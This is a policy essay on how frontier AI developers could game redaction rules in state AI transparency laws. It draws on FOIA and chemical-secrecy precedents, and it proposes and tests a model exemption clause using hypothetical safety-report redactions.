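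A frontier developer can redact text on five grounds, some of which overlap, so it can switch from one to another. If a legislature or court narrows the trade secret ground, developers will probably start describing the same training details as dangerous to the public. A sudden change in the share of redactions claimed under each ground suggests this kind of switching if the total amount of redacted text stays about the same. The developer should have to log the new claim from scratch and explain how publication would cause harm. A regulator can then compare the new explanation with the old one. If a developer defended a passage for two years solely as a commercial secret, it should have to explain when the passage became dangerous.

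### Reusing the same reason

Foster found that agencies often explain redactions with boilerplate until somebody sues, which suggests that a duty to give reasons will produce standard wording. Asking for better wording may not help much. The Justice Department tells agencies to confirm in their letters that they considered whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Its *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025* reports that 63 of 75 agencies said they did so, four said only some of their offices did, five said they did not, and three gave no answer. These numbers measure how many agencies include the confirmation in their letters, but not whether anyone considered harm before sending them.

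A developer's lawyers will probably approve one legally safe sentence for each ground for redaction and attach it to every redaction made on that ground. Software can quickly find repeated wording across a company's reports, but the company can defeat that check by varying the words. A better test is to swap the reasons given for two redactions. If the passages are of different kinds and each reason fits the other passage equally well, neither reason explains why its passage was redacted. The reviewer should be able to send both reasons back to the developer without first deciding whether the redactions are lawful.

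### Refusing to say whether something exists

In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any, an answer lawyers now call a Glomar response. The D.C. Circuit did not rule out such an answer, but it held that the agency must first justify it in public in as much detail as possible. Agencies that track Glomar responses reported about 1,960 in the Justice Department's 2025 survey, roughly one for every 770 FOIA requests received in fiscal year 2024. The true number is higher because some offices do not count them.

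A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, works only if the agency gives it consistently. If the agency said "we have no such records" whenever that was true and refused to answer otherwise, each refusal would reveal that records existed. The agency therefore has to refuse even when it has nothing to hide, which denies the public harmless information and makes the response very hard to dispute.

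The state AI laws leave room for similar gaming. They require a developer to describe a redaction only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. A developer could argue that disclosing a test for a particular weapon would reveal what it fears its model can do, and then remove the passage without marking the redaction. Readers would have almost no way to notice. The best clue is a mismatch between documents, such as when a developer promises in its framework to test for four dangers but discusses only three in its report.

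To prevent this, the law could list specific dangers and require every large developer to give an answer on each. If every company has to state whether it tested its models for the ability to help with biological weapons, a "yes" from one company reveals no secret. A developer should need the regulator's approval before it removes a passage without marking it, and the regulator should publish the yearly number of approvals. Legitimate cases should be few, but a joint test that the government has classified might be one.

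### Running down the clock

A 2016 House committee report on FOIA, which Foster cites, called delay the biggest barrier. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, 339,671 requests were past their legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier. The backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. Requests rose by 14% in a year, and full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% at the 25 large agencies covered in OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). But agencies have also found ways to close old requests without answering them. MuckRock (2026) reports that they increasingly write to ask whether a requester is still interested, and often close the case days later if nobody replies. American Oversight's *Sunshine Week 2026* (2026) describes an Energy Department policy that says the department may close requests made before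 October 2024 unless the requester emails to keep them open. Agencies also send letters asking requesters to clarify their requests. National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) recorded 26 of these letters over two years, and found that the Energy Department had sometimes allowed only three to seven days for an answer.

A frontier developer cannot delay in the same way, because its report is due when it releases the model and anyone can see if the report is missing. It has more freedom over what counts as a release. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, giving outsiders a model mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. A developer could call a large preview an evaluation and postpone its report for months. The text also lets a developer propose its own "reasonable schedule" for summarizing the risks from internal use, instead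 of doing so quarterly. After publishing its report, a developer could also answer a reviewer's questions slowly until the next model makes them seem unimportant.

A regulator could detect most of this by recording when the first outside user got access, when the report appeared, and when it sent each question and received an answer. The law could treat a preview as a release once it reaches a set number of users or lasts a set number of weeks. A developer that misses the deadline for defending a trade secret claim should lose the claim. If the claim is about security, the developer should pay a daily fine instead, because publishing a dangerous passage would put the public at risk.

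### Writing less in the first place

A developer's most effective tactic is to leave a worrying result out of its safety report, which avoids the need to redact anything. FOIA is a poor guide to this tactic because developers write their own safety reports. Omissions are harder to detect than redactions, but they can leave signs. A company may report fewer test results for each model once redaction rules become stricter, or stop giving sample sizes or comparisons with human experts. Outside researchers can also test the released model and, if they find a problem the company's report doesn't mention, ask why.

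To use that last kind of evidence, Cofone and Strandburg propose that suspicious patterns in an algorithm's errors should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation can rebut. Requiring organisations to disclose error rates does little harm, because the rates themselves reveal no secrets. A frontier AI law could work similarly. If a developer reports that a safeguard is effective and outsiders then defeat it easily, the developer would have to produce the underlying results or show why they should stay confidential. This would help only with released models that outsiders can test safely.

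For everything else, detection depends on people inside the company. Illinois protects employees who report a violation of the Act if their job is to assess or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are the most likely to know which results were removed from a draft. But an employee who reports a vague summary may struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it breaks the law. In California, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, though companies often hire outsiders to test their models.

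### Which predictions AI reports support

The evidence comes from voluntary reports and agreements, and most of it concerns Anthropic.

| Predicted behaviour | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | METR rejected none of five redactions in one Anthropic report but thought the company could have released part of one | Weak support |
| Using the wrong ground | METR found an intellectual property label on a passage that contained none | Supported once, with no sign of bad faith |
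| Switching grounds after losing | No regulator or court is known to have rejected a developer's ground under these laws | Untested |
| Boilerplate reasons | Anthropic gave the same three-word reason for four of the five redactions | Some support |
| Refusing to confirm that something exists | Anthropic hid the name of "Model 2" but disclosed that it had assessed the model | Untested, with one example against |
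| Delay | OpenAI may ask its outside assessors to postpone publication, but no report shows that it has | Untested |
| Writing less | METR learned privately of a failed scan and flawed experiments that Anthropic's report had not mentioned | Omission supported |

The last row supports only part of the prediction. Anthropic left those facts out of a voluntary report, so the omission does not show that strict redaction rules cause developers to omit more. Testing that would require comparing reports from before and after a state began reviewing redactions.

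### When overclaiming pays

A developer that cares only about money will make an unjustified redaction when

G > p × F,

where G is what it gains by hiding the passage, p is the chance that someone rejects the claim and a court imposes a fine, and F is the size of the fine.

The statutes set the upper limit on F. California allows up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (for New York, see New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). All three tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so most fines would probably be lower.

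No state publishes a figure for p, but it is probably small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attorney general's office looks closely at a report, a 50% chance that it recognises a bad redaction when it does, and a 20% chance that it then sues and wins. Then p is 1%, and the expected fine for a first violation is $10,000. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $57,000 an hour, so it takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes.

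The table gives the expected fine at different values of p. Overclaiming is profitable whenever the company gains more from it than the expected fine. The last column uses the $10 million maximum that SB 53 contained before legislators reduced it.

| Chance of a fine | $1 million maximum | $3 million maximum | $10 million maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1 million |
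| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |

A company will usually publish one report for all three states, and each state could fine the company over it. That raises the combined maximum fine to $3 million for a first violation in each state and $7 million for a later one. These sums could deter a company from hiding a minor flaw, but probably not from hiding a test result that would lose it a large customer or delay a release.

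The way the laws count violations weakens the fines further. They penalise a failure to publish a "compliant document", so a report with forty unjustified redactions may count as a single violation, just like a report with one. After the first unjustified redaction, a developer risks little more by adding others, except that they make discovery more likely. A legislature could fix this by setting a fine for each unjustified redaction or by tying the maximum fine to revenue. The fines also apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and may redact it.

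How quickly the reviewer acts matters as well as the size of the fine. Suppose hiding a bad result is worth $200,000 a week to a company, and that discovery and a $1 million fine are certain. If the reviewer orders publication after 30 days, the company has gained about $860,000, which is less than the fine. If the order takes a year, the company has gained $10.4 million and keeps $9.4 million after paying the fine.

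Simply raising fines for bad redactions could do harm. A developer that fears an enormous fine may publish a dangerous detail in a doubtful case, so large penalties should apply only to claims that no reasonable company would make. Heavier fines could also lead developers to omit results instead of redacting them. If a bad redaction carries a 50% chance of a $1 million fine and an omission carries a 1% chance of the same fine, the expected fines are $500,000 and $10,000, so the developer will leave the result out. Stricter review of redactions therefore has to be paired with better detection of omissions, through required fields, outside audits and protections for employees who report them.

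The formula leaves out reputation, the risk of leaks and the possibility that people at the company want to be honest. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's critical October review but did not use it. Laws should still account for the least scrupulous developer, particularly when competition puts pressure on every developer.

### Who can challenge a redaction

Only the attorneys general can seek these fines, and they have many other laws to enforce. An office that cannot read the original will usually prefer a case with clearer evidence. The auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 makes detection more likely but cannot impose a fine.

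The good-faith defence, as worded, covers misleading statements but not a failure to publish a compliant document. An attorney general who objects to an excessive redaction would therefore do better to argue that the document fails to comply than that it misleads. The defence may apply if the complaint is that a redaction left a falsely reassuring account. A detailed log would then help both sides, because it records what the company knew and why it thought the redaction was necessary. A log written only after the state complains should carry much less weight.

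Under FOIA, anyone who asked for the records can sue, and a court can make the government pay the legal fees of a requester who has "substantially prevailed". The Navy paid Milner in a settlement although he never got the maps. Without such payments, few residents could afford to take a case to the Supreme Court. But requesters cannot be sure of recovering fees. In December 2025 the Second Circuit cancelled an award against the Social Security Administration because the requester had not won enough, as Law360's *2nd Circuit* (2025) reported.

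If anyone could sue developers, rivals could use lawsuits to search for secrets, and a company might face the same claim in several courts. A narrower right would avoid most of these problems. Anyone could ask the regulator to review a particular redaction, and could sue the regulator if it did not decide within, say, 60 days. The court could order a decision but not award damages. If the challenge succeeded, the developer would pay the challenger's reasonable costs, unless the challenger was a competitor. Few people have used the similar right to petition over chemicals that companies keep secret, so the law should not rely on this right alone. But journalists and researchers already read AI safety reports closely and would have a reason to use it.

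Agencies also need money for reviews. Illinois charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its Act, so its agency could hire a reviewer without depending on the state budget.

### What to measure

FOIA's yearly statistics show how often agencies cite each exemption. The Justice Department also reports how often it upholds each one on appeal (63 times for Exemption 5 in the 2024 fiscal year), but not how often it reverses each one, so these tables cannot show which exemption its staff misuse most. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by recording the exemption claimed in each case alongside the outcome from the start.

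| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions and words removed per report | A sharp rise, or one company far above the others | It falls when a developer writes less |
| Test results reported per model | A fall from one model to the next | The company may have merged several tests |
| Share of redactions by ground | One ground grows as another narrows | A different mix of topics can change it |
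| Reversal rate, by ground | A high rate in a random sample | Complaints alone will make it look too high |
| Share of redactions that are material | Any rise | Reviewers may disagree about what is material |
| Days from a reviewer's question to the answer | Longer waits for embarrassing passages | Hard questions also take longer |

No measure is safe to use alone. Imagine a developer that publishes four reports a year. Its reports contain 40 redactions and 60 test results in the first year, and 10 redactions and 25 test results in the second. Redactions per report fall from 10 to 2.5, which looks like a great improvement, but readers get fewer than half as many test results. A regulator that praised the drop in redactions would teach other companies to reduce theirs by publishing less.

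The reversal rate needs particular care because it can fall either when developers make better claims or when the reviewer becomes more lenient. A second reviewer would help to tell these apart by rechecking a few decisions each year without knowing the first reviewer's answer.

Some of this requires no new law. From 2029, Illinois must publish a yearly report that includes whatever its agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could use the report to count the redactions, the grounds given for them and the reported results in the documents on developers' websites. Researchers could start the same count now with the reports published under California's law. Measuring reversal rates and the share of redactions that are material will have to wait until someone independent has the right to read what the companies removed.

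## A model exemption clause, drafted and tested

A legislature could fit most of the protections against gaming into one clause. The clause below, about 320 words long, would replace the redaction clause in each of the three state laws and leave their duties to publish unchanged.

> (a) Grounds. A developer may redact a document that it publishes under this Act only if publishing the text would:
>
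> (1) cause substantial competitive harm and reveal a trade secret about how to build or test a model, other than one about what the model can do or how well its safeguards work;
>
> (2) give an attacker help that public sources do not and that could reasonably lead to serious harm;
>
> (3) damage national security, as a named federal agency has stated in writing; or
>
> (4) violate federal or state law.
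>
> (b) Burden. The developer must prove that a ground is more likely than not to apply. Its claims receive no deference.
>
> (c) Results. A developer must get approval from the State AI Office (the Reviewer) before redacting a test result, the crossing of a threshold or the failure of a safeguard.
>
> (d) Separable text. The developer shall publish everything it can separate from the protected text, and replace that text with the most specific accurate statement that avoids the harm.
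>
> (e) Log. The developer shall publish the location, length, ground, reasons and review date of each redaction. It shall also list and justify each catastrophic risk test whose result it omits.
>
> (f) Reviewer. When it publishes a document, the developer shall give the Reviewer access to the full document and log, except what federal law forbids it to share. The Reviewer shall check a sample within 30 days and may order publication on 30 days' notice. A court shall hear any appeal afresh.
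>
> (g) Override. Ground (1) does not cover information that the public needs to understand a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it.
>
> (h) Expiry. A redaction under ground (1) ends after one year unless the Reviewer renews it. Other redactions continue, with yearly review, until the Reviewer ends them. This Act does not promise permanent secrecy.
>
> (i) Penalty. If the state proves that a developer had no reasonable basis for a redaction or omission, the developer shall pay up to $1 million for each one.

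The Reviewer would set the details by rule, including a deadline of ten working days for decisions under (c) and a "not yet reviewed" mark for redactions that take effect because the Reviewer missed that deadline.

### What each line decides

| Line | Choice | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Defines the secret by topic and requires substantial harm | General trade secret law, which covers almost anything a rival would value |
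| (a)(2) | Requires a specific benefit to an attacker | "Public safety" with no further test, as now |
| (a)(3) | Relies on a federal agency's written statement | The developer's own judgement |
| (a)(4) | Covers legal duties only | Covering contracts too, which would let developers write their own exemptions |
| (b) | The developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced | The state has to prove that a redaction is improper |
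| (c) | Advance approval for the few facts readers need most | Advance approval for every redaction, or for none |
| (d) | The smallest possible cut, with a substitute | A blank space |
| (e) | Covers omitted tests as well as redactions | A log of redactions only, which rewards leaving results out |
| (f) | An official reads the original soon after release | A private auditor, or a court once somebody sues |
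| (g) | Overrides the trade secret ground only | An override of every ground, which could force out dangerous details |
| (h) | Trade secret claims lapse, but security claims do not | One time limit for both |
| (i) | A fine for each baseless claim | A fine for each document, or for every mistake |

Several of these lines have close precedents in the federal Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). TSCA does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals on the market from disclosure, except for any part that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Lines (a)(1) and (c) divide AI reports in much the same way. TSCA also requires a company that withholds a chemical's identity to supply a generic name that describes its structure "as specifically as practicable", and line (d) applies the same idea.

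Line (g) adapts Hattingh's proposed override. TSCA's override requires the EPA to disclose protected information, regardless of cost, if disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. An official must therefore find a serious risk first. This would work less well for frontier AI, where people often need the information to find out whether the risk is serious.

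The Reviewer could copy a federal form for the log, one that is hard to complete with stock sentences. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantiating claims of trade secrecy* requires companies to answer set questions with specific facts, beginning with what they have done to keep a chemical's identity confidential.

EPCRA, in the U.S. Code (2008), also provides a precedent for the penalty, which it sets at $25,000 for each frivolous claim. Setting the penalty per claim instead of per document is sensible, but $25,000 is less than half an hour's revenue for even the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

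Letting ground (1) cover test methods is the most debatable choice, because the public gains when rivals copy a better safety test. The one-year limit and the override seem a fair compromise, since they let the inventor keep a short lead unless readers need the method to understand the risk.

### Three redactions under both clauses

Suppose a large developer releases a model and redacts three passages from its transparency report.

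The first passage describes how the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests. It gives the order of the training stages and the mix of data in each, which rivals would want to copy. It also mentions that the team that wrote the safety test supplied some of the practice requests used in training. This matters because a model trained on questions like those in the test may pass without being safe.

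Current state law would let the developer cut the whole passage as a trade secret and describe it as "proprietary training methods". Under the model clause, the recipe would probably stay secret for a year, because publishing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The developer would have to publish the remark, which is easy to separate from the recipe. If the developer argued that the source of its practice data was also a secret, the override would defeat the claim, since readers cannot interpret the test score without knowing the source.

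In the second passage, the developer reports that testers got past the model's biology classifier in 9 of 60 attempts. It redacts the numbers on public safety grounds, arguing that a failure rate of 15% would encourage attackers to keep trying, and publishes only the words "some residual risk remains". If someone sued under the present clause, a court that read "necessary" loosely might accept this. Under the model clause, the developer would need approval first and would probably not get it. An attacker could not learn from the rate how to get past the classifier, and the developer already admits in the published sentence that the classifier can fail. If the report broke the attempts down by method and showed that one method always worked, the Reviewer might let the developer redact the breakdown and publish only the combined rate.

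A recent disclosure suggests that companies can publish such numbers safely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used a model to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The public learned how large the gap was and what the company found, without getting instructions for an attack. The parallel is imperfect because the figures describe a past period, while the classifier in the example still fails. Anthropic also chose to publish the figures, which a less candid company might not do.

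The third passage reports a laboratory trial in which 12 of 30 volunteers who used the model succeeded at a step in growing a virus, compared with 4 of 30 who had only the internet. The developer's threshold for extra safeguards is a doubling of the success rate, so the model crossed it. The passage names the step and quotes the model's most useful advice, which could help an attacker. The developer redacts the whole passage, including the result.

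The model clause would let the developer withhold the step and the advice under ground (2), but it would have to publish both success rates and the fact that the AI model crossed the threshold. The developer might replace the method with "Volunteers attempted a practical laboratory task relevant to growing a virus." The present clause arguably requires much the same, since hiding the result is not "necessary" to protect the method, but it doesn't assign anyone to compare the redacted version with the original.

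| Redacted passage | Clause now in state law | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | The whole passage probably stays hidden | The recipe stays hidden for a year, and the overlap with the test becomes public |
| Safeguard's failure rate | Hidden unless the state sues and wins | Public, unless the rate itself reveals a method |
| Hazardous-capability test | Method and result probably both stay hidden | The method stays hidden, and the result becomes public |

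These differences depend on how the developer behaves. A conscientious company could publish the same text under either clause, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor might criticise all three redactions. The model clause matters most for a company that would otherwise redact whatever it could plausibly justify redacting.

### Cost and delay at release

Developers can reasonably worry about a review in the middle of a product launch. Most of the clause avoids this, because the Reviewer checks ordinary redactions after publication. The timetable also looks realistic. METR received versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11 and March 3, and published its review in March, weeks after the model's release. In that time, METR assessed the report's whole argument as well as its five redactions, which is much more work than checking a sample.

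EPCRA also offers a way to save time. When someone petitions for a withheld chemical's identity, the EPA first asks whether the company's reasons would justify secrecy if they were all true. It asks for detailed evidence and checks the facts only if they would. An AI regulator could likewise have a lawyer reject boilerplate on the first reading, and have its biologists check only the claims that would succeed if true.

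The objection is stronger for line (c). If a worrying test result arrives the night before a release, a developer that wants to hide it might have to wait two weeks, which could be a serious disadvantage in a close race. But the developer can always avoid the wait by publishing the result. If it sincerely believes the bare result is too dangerous to publish, a short pause while an expert looks at it seems reasonable.

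### Leaks from the reviewer

An office that holds every developer's unredacted reports would be an obvious target for spies. EPCRA makes it a crime to knowingly disclose a protected trade secret, punishable by a fine of up to $20,000 or up to a year in prison. An AI law should have a similar rule, although it would deter careless or disloyal staff much more than foreign hackers.

Storing less is a better defence. Under line (f), the Reviewer could read the most dangerous passages at the developer's office and keep only the document's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, instead of a copy. Altering the file changes its hash, so an official could confirm years later that the developer has produced the same document, yet the hash reveals practically nothing about a long document's contents. This arrangement is less convenient for the Reviewer, and a few officials would still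 know dangerous details. That risk is worth taking for a small number of trained people, but it is a reason not to give full access to every agency that asks.

The legislature would also have to exempt the full documents from public-records requests. In California, the state constitution requires findings that justify any new limit on public access. The findings in SB 53 cover incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports, but do not mention unredacted frameworks. The exemption should not cover the developer's reasons for secrecy. Under EPCRA, a company's explanation for withholding a chemical's identity is public by default, except for the identity itself and anything else the company shows to be protected.

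### Thinner reports

The strongest objection is that developers will write less once officials can contest their redactions. In the third example, a developer might never mention the laboratory trial, leaving the Reviewer no redaction to check. Line (e) addresses this by requiring the developer to list the trial in the log and justify leaving out the result. A developer that hid the trial would have to omit it from the log too, and would then risk the same fine as for a baseless redaction.

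That helps only if the trial counts as a test. A developer could call it an "informal exploration", or decide not to run a trial whose result it fears. It could also list the trial accurately but describe its implications too vaguely for most readers to see why it matters. The Reviewer could define "test" broadly and compare the log with what employees report, but an exemption clause cannot make a company investigate its own product. The publication duty has to do that by naming the dangers every large developer must test for and the results it must report. A legislature should therefore pass such a list before or with the exemption clause.

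### Conflict between states

A developer that publishes one report for the whole country could face a stricter clause in one state than in the others, but it could usually still obey every law. Under the texts from California, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, a developer "may" redact, so it could publish a passage that a fourth state requires without breaking the rules of the first three.

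The main difficulty is that the strictest state would in effect decide for all the others. If reviewers in two states accepted a redaction and a third ordered publication, the information would become public everywhere. Developers would object that officials elsewhere had judged the claim valid, and that objection would be reasonable when the passage concerned a security risk. States could require a reviewer to consider other states' decisions and explain any disagreement before ordering publication. California and Illinois already let developers follow designated federal standards for reporting incidents, and states could use similar provisions to recognise one another's reviews.

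A more ordinary nuisance would be having to fill out a different form for each state. EPCRA deals with this by requiring newer state laws to use the federal data sheet for hazardous chemicals, while letting states ask for more on additional sheets. States could agree on one redaction log for AI reports and attach their own questions to it, but without a federal law, nothing would require them to keep to the agreement.

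### A lighter version for a small office

A state with one or two officials to spare could not run the full clause well. It could enact this shorter one, which leaves most of the checking to an auditor paid by the developer:

> (a) A developer may redact only on the grounds in the full clause. It may not redact a test result, the crossing of a threshold or the failure of a safeguard unless the law forbids publication, or an independent auditor agrees in writing that the fact itself would help an attacker. (b) A senior officer shall sign a public log that gives the ground and specific reasons for each redaction. (c) The auditor shall read the unredacted document and state publicly whether any redaction would change an informed reader's judgement of the risk. (d) The developer shall show the Attorney General the unredacted document on request. A trade secret redaction ends after one year unless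 the officer signs new reasons.

The signature requirement comes from TSCA, under which a company official must certify that the reasons for a secrecy claim are true. It costs the state nothing and gives one person at the company a reason to read the log carefully. The auditor's public statement follows METR's practice of saying in a sentence whether redactions affected its conclusions. Illinois's independence rules would also help, because they bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bar the developer from making payment depend on the audit's results.

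A state could save more work by letting developers leave routine redactions out of the log, as TSCA lets companies claim certain kinds of information as confidential without giving detailed reasons. The list of excused categories should be very short, perhaps only model weights, passwords and source code. TSCA's list includes specific details of manufacturing processes, and claims in its excused categories do not expire after ten years as others do. A long list for AI could let developers keep most of their training methods secret indefinitely without giving a reason.

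The lighter version would probably produce the same outcome as the full clause for the failure rate and the laboratory trial, because the rule on results is simple enough to apply without a regulator. It would do worse on the training method, where the remark about the practice requests might stay hidden because there is no override and no duty to release separable text. The auditor could announce that a redaction was material, but could not order the developer to publish the redacted text. The state would also give up random checks, the log of omitted tests and any remedy short of a lawsuit, and it would have to trust an auditor who may want to be hired again. The lighter version would still be a considerable improvement on the present clause, and a small office is more likely to keep it running than the full clause.

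### A checklist for judging an existing clause

The questions are roughly in order of importance. A clause that fails either of the first two will probably work poorly, even if it does well on the rest.

1. Does the law list the tests and results that a report must contain?
2. Does someone outside the company have a right to read the original, and a deadline for doing so?
3. Can that person order publication, or only complain?
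4. Must developers publish test results, crossed thresholds and safeguard failures even when they may withhold the methods behind them?
5. Is the list of grounds closed, and does each ground require a specific harm?
6. Who loses if the evidence for a redaction is evenly balanced?
7. Must the developer publish everything around the secret, along with an accurate substitute for what it cut?
8. Could a reader who has seen only the log challenge a redaction?
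9. What happens to a redaction if everyone forgets about it? A trade secret should become public, while a dangerous detail should stay hidden until someone has checked it.
10. Can the public's need for information ever outweigh a trade secret?
11. Would a baseless claim cost the developer more than it gains by hiding the passage?
12. Does the law state that permission to redact is not a promise of permanent secrecy?
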